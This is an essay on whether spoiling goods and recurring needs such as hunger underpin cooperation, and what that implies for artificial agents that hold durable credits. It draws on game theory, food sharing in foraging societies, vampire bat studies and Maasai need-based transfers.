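# Perishable resources, hoarding and the incentives for cooperation among artificial agents

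## Does cooperation depend on goods that spoil and needs that return?

A hunter who kills a large animal often has more meat than one household can eat before it rots. The hunter loses little by giving the rest to neighbours, who can return the favour when their hunting goes well and the hunter's goes badly. A software agent that holds prepaid credits, by contrast, does not get hungry, and its balance does not shrink from one month to the next. One hypothesis is that people and other animals cooperate partly because their goods spoil and their needs return, so artificial agents free of both conditions may have less reason to help anyone.

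Broadly, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent, whether or not the helper loses something by it. The hypothesis mostly concerns cooperation that involves a loss, especially reciprocity, which means accepting a loss to help now because help is likely to be returned later. The opposite tendency is hoarding, which means keeping a surplus for one's own later use when others could use it now.

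*In the Belly of my Brother* (Kimmerer, 2026) illustrates the human side of the contrast with a story reported by the linguist Daniel Everett. A hunter in the Brazilian rainforest had brought home far more meat than his family could eat, and a visitor asked how he would store the excess. He invited the neighbouring families to a feast instead, and when the visitor pressed him he answered, "I store my meat in the belly of my brother." The story is second-hand, and it fits the hypothesis imperfectly, because people in that community knew how to smoke and dry meat, so the hunter could have kept it. The anecdote doesn't show why he shared it. Preserving it may have been too much work, he may have thought a neighbour's goodwill was a safer store, or he may just have done what everyone there did with a big kill.

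*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a newer ecosystem that is partly still a forecast. In it, AI agents from different providers work for users with different goals, and they buy services from one another, share resources, divide work and negotiate. Much of what such agents would hold is money or credit, which, unlike fresh meat, does not spoil.

### Why costly help is a puzzle

Animals sometimes help others at a cost to themselves, even though natural selection would seem to work against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes vervet monkeys, some of which call out when they see a predator while others stay silent. The silent monkeys hear the warnings and run less risk of drawing an attack on themselves, so other things being equal they should do better than the callers, and calling should die out. Kinship partly explains why such help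 persists, since an animal that helps a relative also helps copies of its own genes. But Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, point out that kinship cannot account for the frequent help that unrelated animals give each other.

Game theorists write the puzzle as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to help. Helping costs the helper an amount *c* and gives the other player a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, a player's payoffs are these:

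| | The other player helps | The other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 3 | −1 |
| **Player refuses** | 4 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, whatever the other player does. If both refuse, they get nothing, although they could have had 3 each by helping. The same thing happens in a large population whose members meet at random. Refusers do better on average than helpers in any mixture of the two, yet a population of only helpers does best.

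The biologist Robert Trivers offered a way out in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). If the same two individuals meet again and again, a refusal today can cost the refuser help tomorrow. Suppose that after each meeting there is a probability *w* of another. The expected number of meetings is then 1/(1 − *w*). Let both players use tit-for-tat, a rule that starts by helping and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last. They help each other every time, and each can expect (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A player who never helps takes *b* from a tit-for-tat partner at the first meeting and nothing after that. Reciprocating is the better course when

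(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

Tit-for-tat earns more than refusing only if the chance of meeting again, *w*, exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit, *c*/*b*. With the numbers in the table, this threshold is one quarter. If the chance of another meeting is one half, the players expect two meetings, and tit-for-tat earns 6 while refusing earns 4. If the chance is one fifth, tit-for-tat earns only 3.75, so refusing is better. Impatient players need a higher chance of meeting again. If a player gives the next period a weight δ relative to this one (the discount factor, between 0 and 1), δ*w* must exceed *c*/*b*.

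Meeting this condition makes reciprocity possible but not certain, because two players who both always refuse still have no reason to start helping. Researchers have also long disagreed about how often animals play anything like this game. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, reserve the word "reciprocity" for exchanges in which a cheat could gain at once and partners keep cheats in check by withholding help. They note that Trivers's own animal examples, fish that clean other fish and birds that call warnings, do not fit that description. They consider it unsettled whether other animals reciprocate in this strict sense, though they see biologists increasingly turning to other explanations and cite one review of animal societies that found firm evidence of reciprocity rare. Schweinfurth and Call define reciprocity more loosely, as any exchange of goods and services in which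 each side's help depends on the other's, and conclude that it may be widespread. Their clearest case is the Norway rat. In the usual experiment, one rat moves a platform that brings food to another, and the roles change after a delay of up to six days. Rats give more food to partners that fed them earlier than to partners that did not. Leimar and McNamara accept that rats become somewhat more helpful after receiving help but add that nobody knows how much this matters in the wild.

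The dispute bears directly on the hypothesis about artificial agents. If returned favours explain only a little of the cooperation among animals, then losing the conditions that make returning favours worthwhile would remove only a little of that cooperation.

### The argument in five steps

Two quantities make the hypothesis precise. Perishability is the rate at which a stored resource loses its usefulness to its holder. The retention rate, *s*, is the fraction of a stored unit that survives to the next period, so it is 0 for a good that spoils at once and 1 for lossless storage. A recurring need is a requirement that returns after it has been met and does harm if it goes unmet. Hunger is the obvious example, and an extreme one in vampire bats, which die within two to three days without a meal. The argument then runs:

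1. Decay makes a surplus cheap to give.
2. Recurring need makes future help valuable.
3. Lossless private storage weakens both effects.
4. Artificial agents have such storage and lack such needs.
5. So artificial agents have weaker incentives to cooperate.

An invented example shows how spoilage and need affect the condition *w* > *c*/*b*. A portion of meat is worth 4 to a hungry neighbour tonight and would be worth 2 to the hunter tomorrow if all of it kept. If only a fraction *s* keeps, the hunter gives up 2*s* by sharing. With good storage (*s* = 1) the hunter gives up 2, so sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again exceeds one half. If nine tenths of the meat will spoil overnight (*s* = 0.1), the hunter gives up 0.2 and the threshold drops to one twentieth. Need raises *b*, because a meal is worth far more to someone who would otherwise go without. If the hunter has good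 storage and the neighbour has a full larder, the neighbour can rely on savings instead of a friend's help. Tonight's gift may then be worth only 2.5 to the neighbour, which raises the threshold to four fifths. The figures are arbitrary, but the argument relies on the direction of each change.

Decay and need encourage cooperation in somewhat different ways. Need gives the giver a reason to keep a partner for the future. Decay reduces what the giver loses by giving today, and if the giver loses nothing, there is no dilemma left for reciprocity to solve. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment with pairs of blue jays that illustrates the difference. The birds did not learn to cooperate when the rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma, but they did when cooperating gave each bird a larger reward whatever its partner did. A hunter whose meat is about to rot, and who would have to fend off hungry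 neighbours to keep it (anthropologists speak of tolerated theft), may be nearer to the second case than to the prisoner's dilemma. Such a hunter would share even with people he never expected to see again.

The argument mainly concerns two kinds of artificial agents. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number its designers define. A language-model agent is a program built around a model that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The agent uses this ability to plan, operate other software and deal with people or other agents.

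Agents of the first kind can learn to hoard. In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment* (2025), four reinforcement-learning agents collected berries that they could keep or put down at a central place for sharing. Early in training they put berries down fairly often. Later they almost stopped doing so, and they held berries for longer until the holding time levelled off after about 3,000 episodes. The hypothesis predicts this behaviour, but the training curves alone cannot show that durable berries caused it. Agents may also stop sharing because they never learn to connect a gift now with a benefit much later.

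Language-model agents also raise the question of whose needs count. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes expect that such agents may soon represent the interests of individuals or groups such as companies. An assistant that does its owner's shopping acts on the owner's need for food, since it has none of its own.

### A strong version and a weak one

The five steps can support a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that decay and recurring need are necessary for cooperation, so agents without them will not cooperate, or at least will not keep making sacrifices to do so. The weak claim is that removing decay and recurring need makes cooperation less likely if nothing else changes, because they are among several factors that support it. The others include kinship, reputation, punishment, joint production and trade between specialists.

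One clear and stable case of cooperation that requires sacrifice, among agents with lossless storage and no recurring needs, would refute the strong version but not the weak one. Testing the weak version requires a comparison in which only the retention rate or only the need changes. The size of the effect on cooperation matters as much as its direction, because a real effect could still be too small to concern anyone who builds or governs these systems.

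Decay also affects some of the other supports for cooperation. In the simplest models, help between relatives can evolve when their degree of relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*, and help based on reputation can evolve when the chance of knowing a stranger's record exceeds *c*/*b*. The same ratio sets the threshold for repeated meetings. Anything that reduces what the giver loses by giving (*c*), including rot, therefore makes it easier for kinship and reputation to sustain cooperation, and lossless storage would make it harder.

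Joint production and trade can work without anyone accepting a loss in the hope of a return. Birds that join a flock to lower their own risk from predators also lower their neighbours' risk. Some plants feed ants, which protect the plants from enemies while foraging as usual. Leimar and McNamara call this kind of investment pseudo-reciprocity and stress that cheating is not the main worry, since the partner returns the benefit out of its own immediate interest. The plant needs the ants to keep coming back, but the arrangement does not require either side's goods to spoil.

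Designers of artificial agents can also add mechanisms for cooperation that animals lack. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* tests contracts and mediation between language-model agents, alongside repeated play and reputation. A binding contract can penalize a refusal to cooperate immediately, whether or not the parties' assets spoil.

### Which premises are matters of fact

The premise that a giver loses little by giving away something that decays is mostly conceptual. If the giver's loss is whatever they would otherwise have got from the thing, then they lose little by giving away something that would have rotted. How much would have rotted is a factual question, and the example of Everett's hunter, with his smoking and drying, shows that the type of food alone can't answer it.

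It is also partly true by definition that recurring need makes future help valuable, but this holds only if the partner has something to give when the original giver runs short. Two households that hunt the same herd and fail in the same weeks are poor insurance for each other, however often they get hungry.

The claim about lossless storage is theoretical, and whether it holds depends on the model. Storage gives the holder an alternative to relying on a partner, which favours the hypothesis. But it also leaves the holder with more to give in a bad season and lets people repay a favour months later with something that has kept its value. Observation is needed to determine which effect is larger.

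The claim about artificial agents seems empirical, and its truth can change with how people build and pay for the systems. But it also raises a conceptual question about what counts as an agent's need. A program whose operator must pay for its servers every month has a requirement that recurs and does harm if nobody meets it. Before anyone can count how many agents lack needs, they have to decide whether this requirement is the agent's need, its operator's, or neither in the relevant sense.

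The conclusion follows only if everything else stays equal, and it concerns incentives rather than behaviour itself. Schweinfurth and Call recall that Trivers thought people cooperated because of their emotions, not by calculating costs and benefits. In his account, sympathy moved people to help, gratitude measured what they had received, guilt kept them from cheating and trust guided their choice of partner. If he is right, scarcity and hunger may have shaped human dispositions over many generations, and a person with a full freezer can still have those dispositions. What an artificial agent does with a surplus will likewise depend on its training, including what it learned to value before it had anything to store.

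## Perishable surplus: when giving costs little

A household has 12 kg of fresh meat and eats 2 kg a day. If the meat keeps for three days, the household can eat only 6 kg before the rest rots, so it can give away the other 6 kg and lose nothing. If the household dries the meat so that it keeps for six days, giving away 6 kg means giving up three days' food.

The fresh and dried meat differ in their retention rate, *s*, the fraction of the first period's surplus that the household would still get to eat in the second. With three-day periods, the household eats 6 kg in the first period and has 6 kg left over. The fraction of this surplus it would lose, 1 − *s*, measures how perishable the meat is. By giving the surplus away, the household forgoes 6*s* kg, which is nothing for the fresh meat (*s* = 0) and the full 6 kg for the dried meat (*s* = 1).

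To use these costs in the condition for reciprocity, *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of meeting again, we also need a benefit. Suppose a neighbouring household of the same size has nothing to eat, so 6 kg feeds it for three days, and it will return the favour when the households' luck is reversed. The last two columns show the value *w* must exceed. A day's food may be worth more to the neighbour, who is hungry now, than to the giver, who may have caught something else by the time the stored meat is needed.

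| Meat keeps for | *s* | Cost of giving 6 kg | Threshold if a day's food is worth the same to both | Threshold if it is worth twice as much to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 4 days | 1/3 | 1 day's food | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 5 days | 2/3 | 2 days' food | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 days | 1 | 3 days' food | 1 | 1/2 |

If meat keeps for only three days, the giver loses nothing by sharing it, even if the neighbour moves away tomorrow. But if it keeps for six days and both households value it equally, giving isn't worthwhile for the giver, however likely the households are to meet again.

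### What else makes a gift cheap

Spoilage makes giving meat away less of a sacrifice only when the household has more than it can eat before the meat rots. A hunter's family will finish 5 kg in time, so any gift comes out of their meals. Because the effect of spoilage depends on the catch being large for the household, it is hard to separate from the effects of several other properties.

Scarcity is a shortage relative to what the whole group needs, and food can be scarce whether or not it keeps. Satiation means each further unit is worth less to the holder than the one before. Supply may be unpredictable, so one household has plenty on a day when another has none. Some foods come in large packages, and some are hard to defend against other people. Grain in a locked store is plentiful and safe, and it hardly rots. Ripe berries rot within days, but a picker can stop once the basket holds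 enough for supper.

A large carcass rots, fills one family quickly, comes in a single lump, arrives unpredictably and is hard to hide. Any of these properties may lead people to share it. Gurven (2004), in *To give and to give not*, a review of food sharing in small-scale societies, reports that among the Hiwi of Venezuela the share of food that families gave away increased with both package size and unpredictability, neither of which measures spoilage. Food need not rot for people to share it widely. Honey keeps for a very long time, yet the Ache of Paraguay share it more than any other food except meat, according to figures quoted by Winterhalder (1997) in *Gifts given, gifts taken*.

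Pereda, Zurro and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence and Evolution of Cooperation Under Resource Pressure*, simulated 300 foragers who could not store food, and varied only how scarce it was. In each period, a forager found either one unit of food or none, and needed some minimum fraction of a unit to avoid starving. Those who found food gave a share to someone who had not, and foragers copied the strategies of others who had starved less often. When food was easy to find, the amount they gave drifted at random, because almost any strategy kept them alive. When food was very scarce, no strategy lasted. The foragers settled on a strategy only when scarcity was moderate. They then kept what they needed and gave away the rest, preferring recipients who were themselves generous.

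Surplus food was worthless to its holder in all of these runs, because only avoiding starvation counted. But a surplus alone was not enough to produce a norm of sharing. Other foragers also had to need the food, and there had to be enough of it to save them.

### Tolerated theft

The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed in the 1980s that food sharing may have begun without generosity. Foragers search separately, and sometimes one finds more than a person can eat at once while the others find little. Each portion the finder eats makes the next worth less to him, but a first portion is worth a great deal to a hungry companion. The companion will therefore try harder to get it than the finder will to keep it. A fight would harm both of them more than losing the portion would harm the finder, so he lets the companion take it.

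Winterhalder turned this into a model of marginal value, the value of one more portion to someone who already has a given amount. Portions pass from holder to taker until one more is worth the same to both. For example, suppose *x* kg of meat is worth √*x* to whoever holds it, and one household starts with 12 kg and the other with none. When the first kilogram changes hands, the holder loses 0.15 in value and the taker gains 1. With the sixth, the holder loses 0.20 and the taker gains 0.21. The holder would lose more from a seventh than the taker would gain, so they stop at 6 kg each. In total, the holder loses about 1.0 and the taker gains about 2.4.

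This arithmetic leaves out spoilage, so it shows that satiation alone can make much of a gift worth little to the giver. Spoilage changes the shape of the value curve. If meat spoils in three days, extra kilograms soon add nothing, because the household can't eat them in time. Drying the meat makes the extra kilograms valuable again, so the holder has more reason to resist giving them up. Theft affects the holder much as spoilage does. Winterhalder notes that a forager who saves food risks losing it to companions as well as to spoilage.

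The largest finds may cause no contest. Winterhalder gives the example of two early humans with a giraffe, who can both eat their fill and leave meat that neither wants to take or defend. The second person's share is not stolen, because the finder loses nothing. Winterhalder's earlier paper, *A marginal model of tolerated theft* (1996), accordingly finds that food packages of intermediate size are the most exposed to tolerated theft.

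Tolerated theft and reciprocity both predict that people will share large, irregular catches and that food will go to the hungry, so these patterns don't show which explanation is right. Gurven therefore looks at who controls the food and whether giving depends on getting something back. Under tolerated theft, the holder has little control over who gets the food, and portions go to whoever is hungriest or hardest to refuse, including people who have never given anything. Under reciprocity, the holder chooses, and favours those who have given before or are likely to give later. In the few societies with suitable records, Gurven finds correlations, mostly from 0.16 to 0.65, between what one family gives another and what it gets back. Tolerated theft alone would not produce these correlations.

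The tolerated theft model predicts an equal split only when the takers start with nothing and the holder has no other food. A hunter with a full basket of roots at home should lose more than half of the carcass. The small portions that Ache hunters kept are therefore weaker evidence against tolerated theft than some researchers thought.

The two explanations also imply different effects of drying meat. A holder who shared only to avoid a fight should give less once the meat can be stored, because it is now worth defending. A holder who shared hoping for a return can keep giving, as long as the chance of meeting again still exceeds the new, higher threshold.

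### Partners who hold different amounts

For both partners to gain from reciprocal food sharing, the food must also be worth more to the receiver than to the giver, and this difference must later reverse. Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman (2007), in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing*, point out that if an extra unit of food always adds the same amount to an animal's fitness, the giver loses exactly as much fitness as the receiver gains. Returning the gift later can then only restore what the first giver lost.

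In their model, animals that refuse known cheats can hold out against cheats only when

*c*/*b* < *p*²*mf*.

Here *p* is the chance that an animal survives and stays nearby until the next round, and it is squared because both partners must do so. The second term, *m*, is the chance that a partner remembers a refusal. The last term, *f*, is the probability that a pair with one well-fed and one hungry member had the opposite roles in the round before. If each animal is well fed half the time, and its condition changes between rounds with probability *q* independently of its partner's, *f* equals *q*².

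This makes the condition hard to meet. Even with certain survival and perfect memory, the giver must lose less than a quarter of what the recipient gains if fortunes change every other round on average, and less than a hundredth if they change only once in ten rounds. A season that leaves everyone hungry doesn't help either, because no one has food that is worth more to someone else. Whitlock and colleagues think this is why reciprocal food sharing between unrelated animals is so rare. They count only vampire bats and chimpanzees as well-supported cases besides humans, and kinship explains part of the sharing even in those species.

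The model is somewhat too strict because its animals remember only the previous round. Whitlock and colleagues accept that longer memories would favour reciprocity. They also allow an exception for partners who share more than one resource. If one has excess meat and the other has excess fruit, each can give what it has too much of and receive what it lacks, even if their fortunes stay the same.

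Gifts of food that doesn't rot can meet this condition, but rot makes it much easier to meet, because if the giver loses nothing, the gift meets it however slowly fortunes change. If an owner who gave away dried meat lost half of what the neighbour gained, the gift would fail the condition in both cases above.

### Can free gifts explain costly ones?

One objection is that giving away surplus that would have rotted anyway is no sacrifice, whereas the puzzle was why anyone makes sacrifices to cooperate. The household whose meat keeps for three days starts to sacrifice only when it gives away the seventh kilogram, and spoilage doesn't explain why it would do that. On this objection, the argument's first premise is true but explains only giving that involves no sacrifice.

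The best reply is that gifts the giver doesn't need can start relationships that later support greater sacrifices. A lone reciprocator gains nothing among players who always refuse, so something has to bring the first reciprocators together, and Winterhalder suggests tolerated theft could do it. In a small, stable group, repeated taking gets people used to food moving back and forth before anyone has to risk much. Gurven describes a similar process as "raising the stakes", in which partners begin with gifts they can easily spare and give more as the other responds.

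The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Hiwi women often give roots to women who already have roots, so nobody ends up with more than before. Gurven thinks such gifts may signal a willingness to cooperate, and notes that the giver loses little where food is plentiful but hard to store. He also reports that Ache who gave away a larger proportion of their food were more likely to be fed when ill or injured, which is the kind of later, more demanding help the reply depends on. But the more generous Ache may have been better liked for other reasons, and nobody followed particular pairs to see whether a first easy gift led to a greater sacrifice later.

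Gifts that require no sacrifice may also do little to build trust. Gurven and Jaeggi (2015), in *Food Sharing*, suggest that how much the giver gives up may be critical in showing a willingness to make sacrifices for the recipient. Someone who receives meat that is about to rot learns mainly that the giver had too much of it. Gifts don't show how the giver will behave when food is short until giving requires a larger sacrifice.

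In practice, there is no sharp line between giving away surplus and making a sacrifice. *New paper* (2023), a post on the research site Socialbat about a new biology article, calls the choice between reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity a false dichotomy and compares it to nature versus nurture, where both factors are almost always present. The meat table shows the same gradation. A giver loses something by sharing four-day meat, but so little that a modest chance of a return makes sharing worthwhile. Decay can extend cooperation to gifts that require a small sacrifice, even if it cannot explain those that require the largest.

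Giving food away can benefit the giver even when it has none to spare. *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) models two players, one of whom gathers food each round and decides whether to split it equally or keep more. A player who gets too little becomes too weak to gather in the next round. Keeping more always brings a larger meal now, but two players who care only about their own food may still do better by sharing, because it keeps their partner able to gather. If they are equally likely to gather and the selfish option is to keep everything, sharing is worthwhile under the model's rules once they expect to play more than three rounds.

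### A surplus that never spoils

Suppose a household uses 5 kg of salt a year and acquires 1,000 kg, enough for two hundred years. Salt keeps for ever, so *s* = 1, but the household can give away half and still have enough for a century. A holder can therefore lose little by giving away a good that does not decay, because it may have more than it will ever use.

The more durable a resource is, the more of it a holder must have before it can give some away without losing anything it would use. Any meat beyond three days' meals is surplus, but salt is surplus only when the holder has more than it will use in its lifetime. Impatience lowers that amount somewhat, since a holder with a discount factor of 0.95 a year values salt it would use sixty years from now at less than a twentieth of the salt it needs today.

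This changes if a trader comes by who offers meat, cloth or tools for salt. Every spare kilogram can now buy something the household wants, so giving salt away again means giving up something useful. Gurven argues more generally that tolerated theft is unlikely where trade stops additional units from losing value. Money is the extreme case, because it doesn't spoil and can be exchanged for almost anything. Prepaid credits are more like the salt before the trader arrived if only one provider accepts them and their owner can neither sell them nor ever use them all.

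## Recurring need: why a future partner is worth keeping

The argument's second premise is that recurring needs, such as hunger, make future help valuable and so give people a reason to look after anyone who might provide it. The household with two hundred years' worth of salt will never have to ask a neighbour for salt, but it will still need food every day.

A recurring need is one that returns and does harm if it goes unmet. For a partner to matter, someone else must also be able to meet the need at least sometimes. Each of these three features can occur alone. The urge to yawn returns throughout the day, but stifling it does no harm and nobody else can satisfy it. A chick must break out of its egg or die, but it does this only once, and in many species the parents don't help. A tattooist can give a customer a tattoo that he would have been fine without and will never want again. Sleep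 has the first two features but not the third, because people need it every night and are harmed by going without it, but nobody can sleep for someone else.

A need can also be satisfied for a while, unlike an unlimited want. Someone who has eaten enough stops wanting food for a few hours and loses little by giving the rest away. A miser always wants another coin, so he minds parting with any of them, even though having one fewer would do him no harm. Designers can give artificial agents something closer to hunger by rewarding them for keeping a variable such as energy near a set level. Such agents are called homeostatic agents.

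### Two missed meals

The common vampire bat lives only on blood, and on most nights it gets either a large meal or nothing. According to *foraging vampire bats can expect big meals or none at all* (2015), another Socialbat post, about 7% of 340 adults and 33% of 258 bats under two years old failed to feed on a given night. Vampire bats don't put on fat as other mammals do, so they can store little of a large meal for later. According to a newsletter from Gender Inclusive Biology, a bat dies after 60 hours without food, when it has lost a quarter of its weight and can no longer keep warm. Other estimates go up to about 70 hours. By either figure, a bat that fails to feed two nights in a row will die before it can feed on the third.

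If each night's luck were independent and no bat ever fed another, an adult with a 7% failure rate would miss two nights in a row after about 218 nights on average. About four in five adults would die within a year, and a young bat would last about 12 nights. Yet wild vampire bats can live for up to 16 years (Carter, Farine and colleagues, 2020, *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*). The calculation is crude, since a bat that failed yesterday may hunt harder today, but it shows how much a bat can gain from a companion who will feed it on a bad night.

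Bats that have fed do this by regurgitating blood for hungry companions in the roost. The gift can be worth much more to the recipient than to the donor because a bat loses weight quickly just after a meal and more slowly as it starves. Suppose that *t* hours after a full meal a bat weighs 60 + 40 × (3/8)^(*t*/60) percent of its full weight. Its weight starts at 100 percent and falls to 75 percent after 60 hours, when the bat dies. The exact curve is invented, but the end point matches the newsletter's figures.

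| | Hours left before the gift | Hours left after a gift of 5 points | Hunts still possible before starving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, which has just fed | 60 | 52 | 2 before, 2 after |
| Recipient, which fed 48 hours ago | 12 | 27 | 0 before, 1 after |

The donor loses 8 hours and the recipient gains 15. More importantly, the recipient survives to hunt again, while the donor can still hunt on each of the next two nights. A second gift of the same size would leave the donor with 42 hours, enough for only one of those hunts. Several donors can avoid this by each giving a little. If four bats each gave a quarter of the first gift, each would lose about two hours.

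### What the bats do

The biologist Gerald Wilkinson studied wild vampire bats in Costa Rica from 1978 to 1983. *The social organization of the common vampire bat* (Wilkinson, 1985) describes three groups of 8 to 12 adult females, each group with its own set of hollow trees. Over three years, some pairs roosted together more often than chance would predict, even after accounting for a shared preference for particular trees.

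*Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) reviews Wilkinson's 110 observations of food sharing. In 70% of them, a mother was feeding her pup. Wilkinson knew the relatedness and roosting habits of the bats in 21 of the remaining cases. Sixteen of these were between close relatives, and only one was between unrelated bats. Frequent company also mattered, since all 21 were between bats with a roosting association above 60%.

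To separate the effect of familiarity from that of kinship, Wilkinson took nine bats, almost all unrelated, from two populations. Each night he kept one bat hungry and then returned it to companions that had fed. In 12 of 13 donations, the donor came from the hungry bat's own population. On six occasions, a hungry bat had the chance to receive food from an unrelated bat it had previously fed, and it did so on four of them, more often than chance would predict. Vampire bats became a classic textbook example of reciprocity, although these six occasions were very little evidence.

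Carter and Wilkinson later induced 204 donations among 20 captive bats over two years. The bats had lived together for a long time and all knew one another. The best predictor of how much food one bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat. An increase of one standard deviation in food received went with an increase of 0.32 in food given. The figure for relatedness was 0.07, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Females gave more than males, and bats gave more to partners that groomed them.

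### Family, begging or returned favours

Despite these results, researchers still disagree about why the bats share. Kinship clearly matters in the wild, and may matter more when helping is dangerous. Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, found that bats preferred relatives more strongly when the hungry bat was in a trap than in ordinary trials. One explanation that fits both the wild and captive results is that bats form lasting bonds mostly with relatives, but then favour the partners that help them.

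Donors start most of the feeding by approaching and grooming the hungry bat, and they can easily refuse one that begs. This counts against some critics' suggestion that hungry bats harass others into giving. Another proposal is that bats help everyone in the roost because enough of them are relatives. In one model this works if average relatedness exceeds 0.05, and Wilkinson's wild groups ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, so it could work in some of them. But it doesn't explain why captive bats keep feeding the same partners, or why wild bats prefer relatives within a roost.

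A third alternative is pseudo-reciprocity. A live companion may help keep a donor's young warm or lead the donor to prey, without giving anything up in return. This would count against reciprocity in the strict sense but still support the premise, because the donor would be feeding a companion whose help it will need.

Nobody has shown that bats stop feeding partners that stop feeding them. Carter and Wilkinson (2015), in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, came closest. They fasted 14 females six times in a group with 28 possible donors, and for part of the experiment prevented past donors from feeding them. The females received less food, so other bats did not make up the loss. Females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years had more donors and received more food. Feeding many unrelated bats therefore seems to protect a female against the loss of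 a donor.

In the 2013 data, the food a bat gave a partner in one trial was only weakly related to that partner's last donation to it. Schweinfurth and Call think the bats reciprocate through emotional bonds built over a long time. On this view, a bat helps companions it has come to like, and the favours roughly balance out over months without any bat counting them.

### How strangers become partners

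Hunger alone does not make bats share food. Carter and Wilkinson tested four groups of recently caught bats in 48 fasting trials and saw some begging but no food sharing. Stress may partly explain this, but the bats seem to need a relationship before they share.

Carter and colleagues watched such relationships form. They caught 27 female bats at two distant sites in Panama and put strangers together in small cages, in pairs or groups of four, then moved all the bats into one large group. Over 15 months they ran 638 fasting trials. Among strangers that came to share food, sharing began after an average of 18 days in the small cages and 232 days in the large group, where bats could stay with their old companions.

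Grooming came before food sharing and was much more common. Among the wild-caught females, 78% of possible new pairs groomed but only 16% shared food. A bat that later received food from a new partner groomed that partner more and more until the first donation, and then its grooming levelled off. Food went both ways in 13 new pairs, compared with about five expected by chance.

This is the "raising the stakes" that Gurven suggested for people, but here researchers followed the same pairs from the first favours to the more demanding ones. The easy gift was grooming rather than surplus food, so bats can start a demanding partnership without having anything about to spoil. The first hours seem to matter little, according to *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* (2024), which drew on video of the first six hours of 35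 of these introductions.

### Giving without keeping accounts

A vampire bat can't store fat, so it has both a recurring need and a surplus that won't last. Bats therefore can't show whether need matters apart from decay. Cattle are a better test. A cow lives for years and may have calves, so a herd's retention rate in a good year is above 1. Anyone who gives away ten cattle also gives up any calves they might have had. But drought, disease or thieves can take much of a herd at once.

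Maasai herders in East Africa deal with this through a custom called *osotua*, a relationship in which either partner can ask the other for help. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, gives two rules: ask only if in need, and give if asked and able. Nobody records a debt. Aktipis calls these gifts need-based transfers. If one partner has better luck year after year, animals may keep going to the other, and neither partner has cheated. Cheating means asking without being in need or refusing when able to give. Partners must also look after their herds and use them with restraint, so that being able to ask for help doesn't make them careless.

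Athena Aktipis, the anthropologist Lee Cronk and colleagues simulated herders who followed these rules. Their first model showed that osotua pools the risk of losing a herd. In later versions, larger and better-connected networks pooled more risk, though each addition helped less than the last, and wealth was less unequal than without transfers. In results still unpublished in 2015, they also found that osotua could do better than account-keeping, under which herders track debts and credits.

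An invented case shows why. Two herders each need at least 60 cattle to live on.

| Event | Giving by need | Giving only to those who have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Drought leaves A with 100 and B with 50 | A gives 10: A 90, B 60 | A gives 10: A 90, B 60 |
| Disease kills 10 of B's | A gives 10: A 80, B 60 | A refuses: A 90, B 50, and B gives up herding |
| B's herd, if B still has one, grows to 80, then thieves take 35 of A's | B gives 15: A 60, B 65 | A has 55 and no partner |

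A saves ten cattle by insisting on repayment but loses the partner who could have rescued A later. If B's bad luck lasted longer, insisting on repayment would look wiser, so the case shows only how need-based giving can do better. How often it does depends on how often losses occur and whether they affect both partners.

Aktipis and colleagues found that the choice between the two rules resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by doing what the other does. Two herders do better if they both give by need than if they both keep accounts, but neither gains by switching alone, so a group of account-keepers could stay with the worse rule. Aktipis also says it remains unclear how well need-based giving holds up against cheats. A giver doesn't have to remember past favours, but does have to know what each side has and how much the other is asking for. Herds are hard to hide,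 and hunger may be too, at least among Norway rats. *The smell of hunger* found that these rats adjust their help to a partner's need, apparently by smell, and the partner probably can't fake the odour.

### A stake in someone else's survival

Partners who may need each other later are interdependent, because each has something to lose if the other dies. The biologist Gilbert Roberts calls this having a stake in the other, whether it comes from kinship, repeated dealings or a shared fate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello makes interdependence central to his account of human cooperation. He argues that people who had to find food together had reason to care about their partners' welfare.

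Aktipis turns the idea into a condition by adapting the rule for help between relatives, which requires relatedness to exceed *c*/*b*. Let *k* be the giver's stake in the recipient, where 1 means that the giver values the recipient's survival as much as its own. Let *d* be how many times greater the recipient's need is than the giver's. Giving is worthwhile when

*k* > 1/*d*.

If the recipient's need is four times as great, any stake above a quarter is enough.

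The giver's stake in a partner depends on how easily the giver could replace that partner. Suppose A has a four-in-five chance of needing one rescue in the coming year, roughly the bat figure above, and B could provide it half the time. If A has no other partner, keeping B alive raises A's chance of surviving by 0.4, so A should help if B's need is more than 2.5 times A's. If A has four other equally reliable partners, B makes a difference only when all four are unable to help, which happens one time in sixteen. A's stake in B then falls to 0.025, and A should help only if B's need is more than 40 times A's.

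A wide network thus protects its owner but gives it less reason to save any one member. That reason weakens less for vampire bats, because a hungry bat gets food from four donors on average and may need all of them. It also weakens less if finding a new partner takes most of a year.

### When everyone is hungry at once

B can't rescue A on a night when B is hungry too, so they must go hungry at different times, and A must go hungry often enough to expect to use B's help.

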